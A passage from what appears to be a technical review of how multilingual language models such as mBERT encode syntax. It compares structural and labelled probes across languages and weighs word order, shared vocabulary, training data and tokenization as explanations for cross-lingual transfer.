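Diego-Simón and colleagues then fitted a polar probe, which represents the existence of a link by distance and its type by direction. It adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v,\,v'}\bigl(\cos(v,v')-\mathbb{1}[\text{same relation}]\bigr)^2 .$$

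The sum runs over $N$ pairs of difference vectors, where each vector represents a link between two words. The indicator is 1 if the two links have the same relation and 0 otherwise. The term is smallest when links with the same relation point the same way and links with different relations are perpendicular. To label a new link, the probe picks the relation whose average vector lies closest to the same line as the link's vector. It then identifies the head by whether the link points along that average or against it.

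The polar probe reached an AUC of 95%. A polar probe fitted to a randomly initialised model stayed at 50%, so the linear map cannot create the directions without suitable vectors from the model. The probe also found as many links as the structural probe, although the sentence about the dog and the cat shows that the two parts of its loss conflict. The conflict mostly affects distances between words that are far apart in the tree, which UUAS does not measure.

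On English web text, 70.2% of words had both the right head and the right label for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B. About 128 dimensions were enough. In 2025, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the polar probe's accuracy also fell more slowly than the structural probe's as they inserted more words between a subject and its verb.

These results show that a transformer's vectors contain a subspace in which each relation has roughly its own direction. They are much more precise than the plots but narrower in scope. The polar probe is trained on UD's labels, so it cannot show whether the model's own categories have different boundaries, and the experiments cover only English. Fitting the probe on English and testing its labels on French would measure what the first of the three plots only illustrates.

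### Labelled trees across languages

The closest available numbers come from DepProbe, the labelled probe that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues applied to mBERT in thirteen languages in 2022. Its second matrix, $L$, has one row for each of UD's 37 relations. Multiplying a word's vector by $L$ gives a score for each relation, and the highest-scoring relation becomes the label for the link between the word and its head. In English, the labels were most accurate at layer 7, where 86% were correct.

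DepProbe assigned both the right head and the right label to an average of 60% of words in the language it was fitted on, and to about 22% in other languages. A full parser's accuracy fell from 88% to 35%.

Labels thus transfer worse than links do. Within a language, DepProbe chose the right label for about 90% of the words it attached to the right head, compared with only about 58% across languages. The parser's figures fell similarly, from 97% to 67%, so the probe's simplicity is not the main reason for the drop.

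This picture is much less uniform than the mixed clusters suggest, partly because the thirteen languages include Japanese, Korean and Turkish, which the plots omit. Another reason may be that $L$ reads a single word's vector instead of a difference. If mBERT adds a constant vector to all Turkish words, subtraction cancels it, but under $L$ it shifts each relation's score by a fixed amount, so the wrong relation may score highest. The fall in accuracy therefore probably overstates how much relation directions differ between languages. Xu and colleagues' alignment of class prototypes avoids this problem because it compares distances.

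DepProbe's accuracy also varied between relations. It did nearly as well as the full parser on determiners, auxiliaries, case markers and other relations expressed by a small set of words. It also identified many subjects and, less reliably, objects, which it could not have done from parts of speech alone. It had much more difficulty with clauses that serve as subjects or objects. When it mislabeled the root of a sentence, it most often chose a relation that suited the word's part of speech, such as subject for a noun.

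The same relation can be easier to label in one language than in another. DepProbe correctly labelled 85% of copulas in English, which expresses the copula almost only with "be", and 65% in Japanese, which uses a larger set of words that often serve as auxiliaries too. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found in 2022 that links and labels in RemBERT were again easiest to recover at similar depths, both around layer 17 of 32.

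### Why some relations are easier to recover

In 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues measured how well ordinary structural probes find the links of each relation. They computed UUAS separately for each relation in five models, using English newspaper text annotated with the Stanford scheme, a predecessor of UD which has 42 relations in their data. The measure tests only whether the probe finds the link, not whether it distinguishes one relation from another.

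The probes did best on fixed expressions such as "up to", on passive auxiliaries such as "was" in "was eaten", and on dummy subjects. Copulas and adjectives came somewhat lower, followed by relative clauses and coordinated words. Links between whole clauses were the hardest, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", where "forgot" depends on "burned". Rarity does not explain the lower accuracy on these links, since the training text contained 6,210 of them and 7,448 passive auxiliaries, a much smaller difference than the one in accuracy.

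Three properties of a relation accounted for 74% of the variation in BERT-base and between 61% and 75% in the other four models:

- **Average distance.** The farther apart the linked words are in the sentence, the lower the accuracy. Vigneaux and colleagues used the logarithm of the distance, and doubling it lowers the predicted accuracy by about 17 points in BERT-base.
- **Spread of distances.** At the same average, relations with more varied distances are easier, because more of their links are short.
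- **Diversity of heads.** A relation is harder to recover if its heads are very different words. The measure is an entropy that counts similar words as partly the same, and each additional bit lowers the predicted accuracy by about 8 points. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect.

Vigneaux and colleagues take the effect of diversity as a sign that the models' representation of syntax is only partly abstract. If a model represented "subject of" as a fully abstract relation, it should not matter whether the heads are a few similar verbs or hundreds of dissimilar ones.

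They also tested a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words, to check that the pattern does not come from the treebank or from how they calculated the scores. This model has the same architecture as the original but cannot learn word order. Its best UUAS was only 9.3%, and the three properties accounted for 20% of the variation between relations. Fixed expressions, which were among the easiest relations for the normal models, were among the hardest for this one.

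## Word order and other grammatical differences that weaken transfer

Probes transfer well between Spanish and French, but a probe fitted on Chinese does worse on French than the baseline. Differences in grammar could explain this, though a structural probe should not be sensitive to all of them. Its loss depends only on tree distances, which can be the same in two languages with different word orders. A difference in word order can therefore weaken transfer only if it changes how the model arranges the word vectors.

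### Measuring how much two grammars differ

Typological distance measures how much two languages differ in features that linguists have catalogued. The best-known catalogue is the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS). In *Order of Adjective and Noun*, which covers one WALS feature, Dryer counts 879 languages that put the noun first, 373 that put the adjective first and 110 with no dominant order. WALS has about 200 features and 2,662 languages, but 84% of the values are missing, according to *A study of conceptual language similarity* (2023). In Grambank, a newer catalogue, only 24% are missing.

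*URIEL and lang2vec* (Littell, Mortensen and colleagues, 2017) combined several catalogues into one database, URIEL, which represents each language as a vector. The usual distance between two languages is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT* (Xu, Gui and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the vectors with relative clauses. English puts the clause after the noun, Japanese puts it before, and Hungarian allows both. With one entry for each order, English is (1, 0), Japanese is (0, 1) and Hungarian is (1, 1). The distance is 1 between English and Japanese and $1-1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.29, between English and Hungarian.

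*A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (2024) explains that URIEL can predict missing values from languages that are close in ancestry, geography and other features. These predicted values make related and neighbouring languages look more alike than the evidence warrants. There are no typological data for 31% of the languages in URIEL's distance calculations, and *URIEL+* (2024) warns that these distances rest on default values. The languages in most probing studies are better documented, but even for them a catalogue often gives a single value where usage is mixed. APiCS's *Order of adjective and noun* uses French "la maison rouge" as its example of a noun before an adjective, but French also has "la vieille maison", where the adjective comes first.

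In *On Difficulties of Cross-Lingual Transfer with Order Differences*, Ahmad, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used treebanks of 31 languages to calculate how often a dependent comes before its head. They did this for 52 kinds of grammatical link, such as an adjective depending on a noun. Comparing the 52 frequencies for two languages gives their word-order distance. The distance from English is 0.06 to Norwegian, 0.09 to French, 0.23 to Chinese, 0.26 to Arabic and 0.49 to Japanese.

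All these distances are the same in both directions, so they alone cannot explain why transfer works much better from English to Arabic than from Arabic to English.

### Adjectives before and after the noun

In 2020, Chi and colleagues tested whether a probe can find links between adjectives and nouns when their order was rare or absent in its training data. They chose languages in which almost all adjectives are on the same side of the noun, trained a probe on each, and measured how many of these links each probe found in French. French has both orders, so they could compare the two without changing the source or target language.

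| Probe fitted on | Adjectives before the noun in that language | French links found, adjective first | French links found, noun first |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 100.0% | .932 | .900 |
| Chinese | 100.0% | .801 | .826 |
| Latvian | 99.7% | .752 | .811 |
| English | 99.1% | .906 | .898 |
| Finnish | 98.5% | .834 | .840 |
| Czech | 95.4% | .830 | .894 |
| *Average of these six* | | .843 | .862 |
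| Farsi | 9.6% | .873 | .882 |
| Indonesian | 4.9% | .891 | .893 |
| Arabic | 0.1% | .834 | .870 |
| *Average of these three* | | .866 | .881 |

Both groups of probes score slightly higher on French adjectives that come after the noun, whichever order they were fitted on. The average difference is 1.9 points for the first six probes, which were fitted on adjectives before the noun, and 1.5 points for the other three, which were fitted on adjectives after it. These results therefore don't show that a matching word order helps. Farsi falls below Chi and colleagues' cut-off of 95% in one order, but leaving it out changes the averages by less than half a point.

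The Chinese probe finds more than 80% of the French adjective links but only about half of all French links, and the Arabic probe is similar. Adjective order therefore does not explain why these two probes perform poorly on French.

One weakness of the test is that most French adjectives are next to their noun, so a probe that simply places neighbouring words close together would find these links in either order. Chi and colleagues do not report how many of these links a baseline that joins each word to the next would get right. A stricter test would use phrases such as "une maison très ancienne" ("a very old house"), in which another word separates the adjective from the noun.

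The result is compatible with the t-SNE plots, where adjectives before the noun and adjectives after it form separate clusters, because the probe uses only the length of a difference vector to find a link, while the clusters also depend on its direction. Suppose the projected difference between noun and adjective is (0.8, 0.6) when the adjective comes first and (0.8, −0.6) when it comes second. Both vectors have a squared length of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, the correct value for a single link, but the angle between them is 74 degrees, so they could easily form two clusters. A probe that stretched or shrank either axis would still give both vectors the same length, because squaring removes the minus sign.

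A probe can therefore recover adjective links in both orders even if mBERT does not represent the two kinds of adjective as one relation.

### Subject, verb and object

Languages also differ in how they order the subject, verb and object, which could plausibly mislead a tree probe. English puts the verb between the subject and the object (SVO), while Japanese puts it last (SOV). In a sentence ordered like "the dog the cat chased", meaning that the dog chased the cat, the two nouns are close together but not directly linked. English sentences rarely have the subject and object on the same side of the verb, so a probe fitted on English might place these nouns too close together.

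Chi and colleagues did not repeat their adjective test for clause order. The early evidence on clause order comes from Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019). In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, they retrained mBERT to label parts of speech in one language and tested it on others. The table gives the average percentage of correct labels, excluding tests on the training language.

| Trained on | Tested on SVO languages | Tested on SOV languages |
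|---|---|---|
| SVO languages | 81.6 | 66.5 |
| SOV languages | 64.0 | 64.2 |

Pires and colleagues concluded that mBERT can apply learned structures to a new vocabulary but does not learn to rearrange them for a different word order. Their table supports this only in part. If shared word order mattered, it should help for both SVO and SOV languages. Training on the same order is 17.6 points better than training on the other order for SVO languages, but 2.3 points worse for SOV languages.

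Ancestry may explain the difference. Of the 24 SVO languages in the comparison, 19 are Indo-European, so many pairs are related. The ten SOV languages include Basque, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish, which are not known to be related to one another. Transfer between closely related SOV languages is excellent. A model trained on Urdu labels 91.1% of Hindi words correctly, although the two languages use different scripts. The results for adjective order are also uneven. Languages that put the noun first gain 8.7 points from a source language with the same order, while those that put the adjective first lose 1.8.

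Clause order also cannot explain the Chinese probe's low scores, because Chinese is an SVO language like English and French. Chinese also puts adjectives before nouns, as English does.

Transfer may also weaken because languages mark the subject and object with different cues. English relies on word order, whereas Russian has case endings and freer word order. If mBERT relied on word order in English and case endings in Russian, it might represent the same relation differently in the two languages.

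Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, tested how much mBERT and XLM-R depend on word order and morphology. They hid one content word in each sentence and measured how often each model restored it. They repeated the test after swapping heads with their dependents, and again after shuffling all the words. The table gives the results for mBERT.

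| Language | Correct, intact sentence | Correct, heads swapped | Correct, all words shuffled | Relative loss from swapping | Words moved by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 73% | 46% |
| Chinese | 44.3% | 13.3% | 2.3% | 70% | 48% |
| Spanish | 25.1% | 6.3% | 1.3% | 75% | 45% |
| Russian | 27.6% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 77% | 57% |
| German | 14.3% | 7.8% | 1.3% | 46% | 34% |

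Swapping heads leaves every Russian case ending in place, but it hurts predictions in Russian as much as in English. The results for XLM-R are similar. Feldman and colleagues suggest that endings and function words reduce the loss in German. But swapping also moved the fewest words in German and the most in Russian, which may explain why German has the smallest loss and Russian the largest.

Word endings also matter. When Feldman and colleagues replaced every word with its dictionary form, including the word to be restored, mBERT's accuracy fell by 58% in German, 57% in Russian, 43% in Spanish and 24% in English. It did not fall in Chinese, which has almost no endings to remove. mBERT therefore seems to use endings where a language has them, but to need word order everywhere. The altered sentences are ungrammatical, so the experiment cannot separate the loss of word order from the general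 effect of nonsensical input. It also does not test transfer between languages.

Larger and newer models may represent word order separately from the language itself. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) examines attention heads that affect word order when a multilingual model translates. It replaces a head's output with that head's average output for a different target language. If the two target languages have the same word order, the model's predictions hardly change. If their orders differ, the predicted part of speech shifts towards the other language's order, but words from that language do not become more likely overall. A model like this could process the grammar of two languages in the same way and change only the component that controls word order.

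### Word order link by link

In 2018, Ahmad and colleagues trained parsers on English and tested them on 30 other languages. The parsers received each word's correct part of speech and a fixed word vector aligned across languages, rather than mBERT representations. The drop in accuracy from English to another language correlated at about .90 with the distance between their word orders.

Ahmad and colleagues also varied how much word-order information the parser could use, which makes their evidence stronger than a correlation alone. The table compares their most and least order-sensitive parsers by the percentage of words attached to the right head.

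| Tested on | Distance from English | Order-sensitive parser | Less sensitive parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 91.8 | 90.4 |
| Norwegian | 0.06 | 81.8 | 80.8 |
| Arabic | 0.26 | 32.9 | 38.1 |
| Hindi | 0.40 | 25.9 | 35.5 |
| Japanese | 0.49 | 15.2 | 28.2 |

Learning English word order helps a parser slightly in English and Norwegian but harms it considerably in Hindi and Japanese. The two parsers differ in other ways too, but Ahmad and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison. They gave one parser the distance between two words and their relative order, and gave another only the distance. Removing the order raised average accuracy slightly, from 63.9% to 64.6%, but removing the distance as well lowered it to 28.2%. Transfer therefore depends on information about which words are close together.

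The advantage of the parser less sensitive to word order grew as a language's order differed more from English in links between nouns and prepositions or postpositions, nouns and adjectives, and verbs and auxiliaries. The pattern was less regular for verbs and their objects. Nouns that are objects of verbs make up only about 3% of all words, so the difference between SVO and SOV order directly affects few links. Shorter links are far more common. In English, the dependent comes first in 81% of links between adjacent words, compared with an average of 68% across the languages. The parsers trained on English scored about 80% on dependents just before their head but only about 40% on dependents just after it.

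A structural probe ignores the direction of links, so it might be less vulnerable to such differences. Ahmad and colleagues' distances can be compared with Chi and colleagues' 2020 scores for the nine languages, besides English, that appear in both studies. The English probe tends to find fewer links in languages farther from English, with a rank correlation of about −.7. But some languages are harder to probe in the first place, and the English probe's shortfall against the target language's own probe does not increase with distance across the nine. The shortfall is 14.0 points in French, the closest language, and only 7.4 points in Arabic, the most distant. Nine languages are too few for a firm conclusion, but the strong relation that Ahmad and colleagues found for parsers does not carry over straightforwardly to probes.

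Ahmad and colleagues also found that the best source languages were those closest, on average, to the others in the sample. The same may be true of the mBERT results, where seven of the eleven languages are European, including the five best sources. A sample with more Asian languages might produce a different ranking.

If word order causes part of the loss, changing the order should reduce it. *Implicit Word Reordering with Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Lingual Dependency Parsing* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which Arviv and colleagues rearranged the words of source-language sentences to match the order of the target language, and transfer improved. Nobody appears to have refitted a structural probe on sentences reordered this way, which would test this explanation directly in mBERT.

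### Comparing whole grammars

In 2022, Xu, Gui and colleagues measured how much mBERT's representations of grammatical relations differ between each pair of 24 languages. Like Chi and colleagues, they represented each link between a head and its dependent as the difference between the two words' vectors, but they used the vectors from layer 7 without a probe. This gave them a set of difference vectors for each language, each labeled with a UD relation.

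To compare two clouds, they used optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way of moving one cloud onto the other. If $v$ and $v'$ are the vectors of two links and $r$ and $r'$ their relations, moving one link onto the other costs

$$\sqrt{\lVert v-v'\rVert^2+W(r,r')^2}\, ,$$

where $W(r,r')$ is the transport distance between all the vectors of relation $r$ in one language and all those of $r'$ in the other. The distance between the languages is the total cost under the cheapest matching. It is small if the same relations occur about equally often and have similar vectors.

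Xu, Gui and colleagues compared their mBERT-based distance between languages with one from formal linguistics, which is based on a list of yes-or-no parameters that describe each language's syntax. They found a rank correlation of .80 and took it as a sign that mBERT learns syntactic differences properly. But the correlation was already .72 for mBERT's input layer, which has no information about context, and .68 for an untrained copy of the model.

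These high baselines mean that most of the agreement does not depend on what mBERT computes from context. The untrained copy keeps the trained vectors for word pieces, so related languages that share vocabulary will look similar in it. The frequency of the relations also matters, because a language that uses case endings instead of prepositions has fewer preposition links, which increases its distance from English in any model. Training on context adds .08 to the correlation obtained with the input layer's distances, and this increase is the relevant evidence about mBERT's syntax. The comparison covers only 19 of the 24 languages, because the formal distances were not available for Arabic, Farsi, Hebrew, Latvian and Vietnamese.

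Xu, Gui and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT to parse one language and measured how much accuracy it lost on another. The loss correlated strongly with the distance between the two languages' representations at layer 7. The correlations were weaker for the input layer (.51) and for an untrained copy of mBERT (.45). The representations mBERT computes from context therefore predict transfer better than vocabulary and the frequency of grammatical relations do.

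They then predicted the layer-7 distances from 116 WALS features, using a model that combines many small decision trees. The features explained 85% of the variance in cross-validation. The predicted distances correlated at .89 with the real ones, compared with .68 for URIEL's syntactic distance and .58 for a plain average of all the features. Weighting the features therefore improves the prediction, and the most important features mostly concerned word order.

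There are two reasons for caution. The prediction model was fitted on 23 languages, which form only 253 pairs, and each pair shares a language with 42 others. If the cross-validation held out pairs instead of languages, both languages in a test pair usually also appeared in the training pairs. WALS also has values for most word-order features in all 23 languages, but for many other features in only 14 to 19, so word order may be the strongest predictor partly because its data are more complete.

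A test on new languages avoids the first problem. Xu, Gui and colleagues used the predicted distances to rank source languages for Czech, Catalan, Hungarian, Tamil and Urdu, then compared the ranking with actual parsing results. Their ranking scored 77.0, where 100 is a perfect ranking. URIEL's syntactic distance scored 71.7, compared with 61.6 for a distance based on ancestry and 52.6 for geographic distance. This suggests that grammar is a better guide than ancestry, although the sample is small and the improvement over URIEL is modest.

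Latvian shows how grammatical similarity can differ from ancestry. It is Indo-European but has structural similarities to Finnish and Estonian, and mBERT's distances do not group it neatly with its relatives. Chi and colleagues' 2020 results fit this pattern. The Finnish probe finds more of the syntactic links in Latvian than the German, English, French or Spanish probe does, although those four languages are related to Latvian and Finnish is not.

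Newer models also transfer better between languages with similar grammars. *Investigating the Structural Properties of Linguistic Biases in Multilingual Language Models* trained part-of-speech classifiers on four decoders with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy in other languages correlated with their syntactic similarity to the training language, as measured by URIEL, most strongly in the early to middle layers. The study did not control for shared vocabulary or script. Syntactic similarity also correlated with similar vectors for single dictionary words, which have no word order, so part of the correlation with accuracy probably comes from other things that syntactically similar languages share.

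In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained small bilingual models with controlled amounts of text in each language. They tested for structural priming, in which a sentence makes another sentence with the same structure more likely, even in a different language. The effect was less robust for less similar languages, so unequal amounts of training text cannot fully explain weaker transfer. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* also found more transfer between typologically similar languages.

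Grammatical differences may matter more for transfer than for how well a model learns each language. The review *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that syntax alone explains little of why some languages are harder to model than others, after correcting for how the models split words, but that it remains important for transfer.

### Subjects in ergative languages

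Some languages differ in what counts as a subject. English uses one form for the one who laughs ("she laughed") and the one who chases ("she chased the dog"), and another for the one who is chased ("the dog chased her"). An ergative language instead gives the one who laughs the same form as the one who is chased. If English were ergative, "she chased her" would stay the same, but "she laughed" would become "her laughed". Basque works this way, as do Hindi and Urdu in some kinds of sentence.

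*Deep Subjecthood* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues, 2021) tested whether mBERT represents this difference. For each of 24 languages, the researchers trained a small neural network to distinguish the subjects of verbs that have an object from the objects themselves, using only the nouns' mBERT vectors. At layer 10, these classifiers averaged 82.6% accuracy on languages they were not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy exceeded 90% for some pairs of languages.

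They then applied the classifiers to subjects of verbs without an object, such as "the lawyer" in "the lawyer laughed". The training data contained no nouns in this role. Most of the classifiers grouped these nouns with the subjects, but those trained on Basque, Hindi or Urdu did so less often.

In Basque, an intransitive subject has the same case ending as an object, so a classifier trained and tested on Basque could be labeling it an object because of its spelling. But classifiers trained on the three ergative or partly ergative languages were also more likely to label intransitive subjects as objects in other languages, where the Basque or Hindi endings do not occur. mBERT thus appears to place subjects and objects along similar directions across languages while preserving some of the differences in how each grammar separates the two.

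The evidence for ergativity is thin because it comes from three languages, only one of which is fully ergative. Even the Basque classifier did not consistently treat intransitive subjects as objects, and the Finnish and Estonian classifiers also leaned towards treating them as objects, although neither language is ergative. Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest that mBERT is biased towards the English system because most of its training text is in languages that work like English.

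A structural probe would hardly detect the difference between ergative and accusative alignment, because a noun is one link from its verb in the dependency tree whether the grammar treats it as a subject or an object. Chi and colleagues' clusters could have revealed the difference, but none of their eleven languages is ergative, and Universal Dependencies gives transitive and intransitive subjects the same label even in Basque, an ergative language.

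The classifiers relied on more than grammar. They gave no clear classification to the subjects of passive sentences, such as "the lawyer" in "the lawyer was chased by a cat", which are grammatical subjects but do not perform the action. They were also 16% more likely to classify nouns for people and animals as subjects than nouns for things, after controlling for the nouns' actual role. Since people and animals tend to perform the action in any language, some of the transfer between languages may come from the nouns' meanings.

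## Vocabulary, training data and probe quality as rival explanations

Besides similar grammar, Spanish and French have the same alphabet and thousands of similar words, mBERT learned both from large Wikipedias, and probes work well on both. Any of these could make transfer between them look better than transfer from Chinese or Arabic, even if mBERT represented the grammar of all four languages in the same way.

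### Shared word pieces

mBERT has a single vocabulary of word pieces for all its languages, so a number, a name or a string such as "nation" gets the same input vector in English and in French. Shared pieces could help transfer in two ways. A probe might learn where particular pieces tend to sit in a tree and then recognise them in the target language. In that case it transfers knowledge of words, and the shared subspace is an illusion. Alternatively, the shared pieces might act as anchors while mBERT is learning, pulling the rest of the two languages' vectors into line. The subspace would then really be shared, and the vocabulary would explain how that came about.

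An English-only BERT provides an example of transfer by word recognition. In 2019, Pires and colleagues trained one to find names in English text and tested it on other languages. Its accuracy was lower when the names in the two languages shared fewer word pieces, and close to zero for languages in other scripts.

The mBERT transfer scores from 2020 do not follow this pattern. Arabic and Farsi use nearly the same script, and Farsi has borrowed many Arabic words, so each would be a good source for the other if the pattern held. The Farsi probe finds 64.0% of the links in Arabic, fewer than the probes fitted on Czech, French, Spanish, German, English and Indonesian, all of which use the Latin alphabet. The Arabic probe finds only 51.7% of the links in Farsi, while the Czech probe finds 61.3%.

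Chi and colleagues conceded that they could not always tell whether transfer between two languages came from shared word pieces or from deeper sharing. They noted that pairs with minimal overlap still showed some transfer. But even those pairs share digits, punctuation and foreign names, so a clean test needs a model trained without any overlap.

### Models trained without a common vocabulary

In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) removed vocabulary overlap by shifting the code of every character in English Wikipedia by a large constant. The resulting "Fake-English" has the grammar and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with any real language. They then trained small BERT models on pairs of languages and compared, for example, English–Spanish with Fake-English–Spanish.

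*Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) points out that shifting characters can change how the tokeniser splits words. Two other studies avoided this problem. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) added a language prefix to every vocabulary entry, so that "Paris" became one item in English and another in French. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) split the text first and then gave the second language's tokens new IDs.

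All three teams trained their models further on an English (or Fake-English) inference task and tested them on the other language. The task, XNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing scores 33%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Experiment | Tested on | Shared vocabulary | No shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
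| K and colleagues, masked words | Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 |
| | Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| | Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 |
| Wu and colleagues, masked words | French | 74.0 | 72.1 |
| | Russian | 68.1 | 67.5 |
| | Chinese | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| Kallini and colleagues, next word | Spanish | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| | German | 69.4 | 35.0 |
| | Turkish | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| | Chinese | 63.3 | 36.4 |
| | Arabic | 61.3 | 32.9 |
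| | Swahili | 48.2 | 33.8 |

Removing the overlap lowers scores by less than 2 points in the 2019 models, which learned to fill in masked words as mBERT does. In the 2025 models, which are small decoders with 85 million parameters, it lowers scores by 12 to 34 points and leaves several languages at or near chance.

Only Wu and colleagues tested parsing. Without a shared word-piece vocabulary, the percentage of words with the right head and label fell from 73.0 to 72.3 in French, from 57.0 to 56.2 in Russian and from 28.3 to 27.4 in Chinese. French was 44.7 points ahead of Chinese with shared vocabulary and 44.9 points ahead without it. For these models, shared vocabulary explains neither why transfer to French works nor why transfer to Chinese is so much worse.

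Sharing the layers of the network mattered far more. When each language had its own copy of the first three of eight layers, parsing accuracy fell by 2.8 points on average, and with six separate layers it fell by 17.8. Wu and colleagues suggest that models learn similarly shaped representations for different languages, and that a model with limited capacity overlaps these representations to save space. They also found that a rotation could align BERT models trained separately on single languages. An English parser then worked on French at least as well with two aligned models as with one bilingual model, although the monolingual models shared no word pieces or layers. However, fitting the rotation required translated sentences.

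### Why the experiments disagree

Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, offer a possible reconciliation. They trained models on English, French, Arabic or Hindi together with an altered copy of the same language. When the copy differed only in script, transfer was about as good as training on the copy directly. When it differed in both script and word order, the lack of shared tokens could lower part-of-speech tagging scores by more than 40 points. Shared tokens may therefore matter most when the model cannot use word order to match up the two languages. But some of the copies had their words reversed or randomly shuffled, a much greater difference than between any two natural languages.

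This doesn't resolve the conflict in the table. Hindi, which puts the verb last and has a considerably different word order from English, lost only half a point in the 2019 experiment, while Spanish, which is much closer to English, lost 32 points in the 2025 one. The cause is more likely the difference between masked-word and next-word training, or something in the training data, but none of these experiments varied only the training task.

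Kallini and colleagues also separated shared pieces with similar meanings in the two languages from those with different meanings, such as "pie", which means "foot" in Spanish. Models that shared either group did better than models that shared nothing. For Arabic, models that shared only the similar group scored 61.1%, nearly as much as with full overlap, while those that shared only the other group scored 49.4%. The similar pieces make up just 10–20% of the text. In Arabic and Chinese, they are often English words used within sentences, so languages with different scripts can still have anchors.

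Performance on natural language inference may also be a poor guide to performance on syntactic tasks. *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling* (Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček, 2023) found that greater vocabulary overlap between languages went with better results on inference and named entity recognition, but worse results on part-of-speech tagging and dependency labeling.

The masked-word models are the closest comparison to mBERT, and their results make it unlikely that shared vocabulary is the main reason probes transfer. The 2025 results make this an open question again for decoders. Neither set of experiments used structural probes, so a model could still transfer well on these tasks while encoding tree distances along different directions in each language.

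### A space divided by language

Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, put much more weight on vocabulary. They gave mBERT the same sentences in 28 languages and compared its summary vectors, each of which represents a whole input. The vectors for different languages became less alike in deeper layers. Grouping the languages by how similar their vectors were produced a tree much like linguists' family tree. In the early layers, this tree almost exactly matched one built only from counts of shared word pieces.

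Singh and colleagues concluded that mBERT divides its space by language and that the shared vocabulary strongly biases it towards the family tree of languages. This need not conflict with a shared syntactic subspace because, as Chi and colleagues replied in 2020, the subspace is a small part of the vector, so languages can share it and still differ in most directions.

The effect of vocabulary also seems weaker in layers 7 and 8, where structural probes work best. In layers 1 to 5, the language trees often separated Kazakh, which uses Cyrillic script in this data, from its relatives Turkish, Azerbaijani and Uzbek. From layer 6 onwards, the trees grouped all four together, so by then mBERT had begun to group these languages by something other than spelling.

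### Amount of training text

A language with little training text should have poor word vectors, so a probe trained and tested on that language should do poorly, and transfer to and from other languages should also be poor. Google oversampled small Wikipedias and undersampled large ones when training mBERT, which reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

Latvian has a far smaller Wikipedia than Chinese, yet a probe trained and tested on Latvian gains slightly more over the baseline than one trained and tested on Chinese. The hold-one-out probe also recovers the largest share of the possible gain in Latvian and the smallest in Chinese. A shortage of text therefore cannot explain why other languages' probes do so badly on Chinese. Limisiewicz and Mareček likewise found, across nine languages, that the loss from sharing one probe was more closely related to a language's grammatical similarity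 to English than to the size of its Wikipedia.

In their experiments with Fake-English models, K and colleagues used one gigabyte of text for both Spanish and Russian, and neither language shared any characters with Fake-English. Spanish still scored 5.2 points higher than Russian on translations of the same test questions. Neither shared vocabulary nor the amount of text can explain this gap, although differences in translation quality might.

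### How the model splits words

Word splitting could be a particular problem for Chinese, Finnish and Arabic. mBERT splits Chinese into single characters, although many Chinese words have two or more. Finnish forms long words by adding several endings to a stem. Written Arabic attaches many prepositions, conjunctions and pronouns to adjacent words, while UD treats them as separate words. A structural probe represents a word by the average of its pieces' vectors, so a poor split could make the information the probe uses harder to recover.

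How text is split into tokens can by itself change how much syntax a linear probe recovers. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained four small models on the same text in six languages, including Arabic and Chinese, and varied only the tokenization method. Linear probes labelled dependency links in the languages they were trained on. Their average score was 48.1 out of 100 with one method and between 57.3 and 58.8 with the others. In a larger experiment on 20 languages, longer tokens tended to go with better labelling (rank correlation .68). A 10-point gap between two languages could therefore come entirely from tokenization rather than grammar.

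For mBERT, one can narrow this down by looking at how probes behave within and across languages:

| Language | Gain of its own probe | Share of that gain recovered by a probe fitted on the other ten |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 22.1 | 32% |
| Finnish | 21.4 | 74% |
| Arabic | 15.7 | 85% |
| Average | 22.0 | 70% |

The Chinese probe's gain is average, so splitting words doesn't destroy the syntactic information in Chinese. That information seems to lie partly along directions that the other languages don't use. Grammar might be responsible, or the splitting might be, since the average of two character vectors could differ systematically from the vector of an unsplit word. Refitting the probes only on one-character Chinese words would help to distinguish these two explanations.

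Finnish shows little sign of a special problem. Arabic has the opposite pattern from Chinese. Probes trained on other languages recover most of what can be recovered in Arabic, but the Arabic probe gains little, so its poor transfer to other languages may come from a weak probe rather than unusual grammar.

### Probes that work better in some languages than others

Probe quality could explain much of the 2020 matrix. Across the eleven languages, a probe's UUAS on its own language has a rank correlation of .90 with its average UUAS on the other ten. The correlation is about .6 using the gain over the baseline instead of the raw score. Languages with weaker probes also tend to have subspaces at larger average angles to the others (correlation .86).

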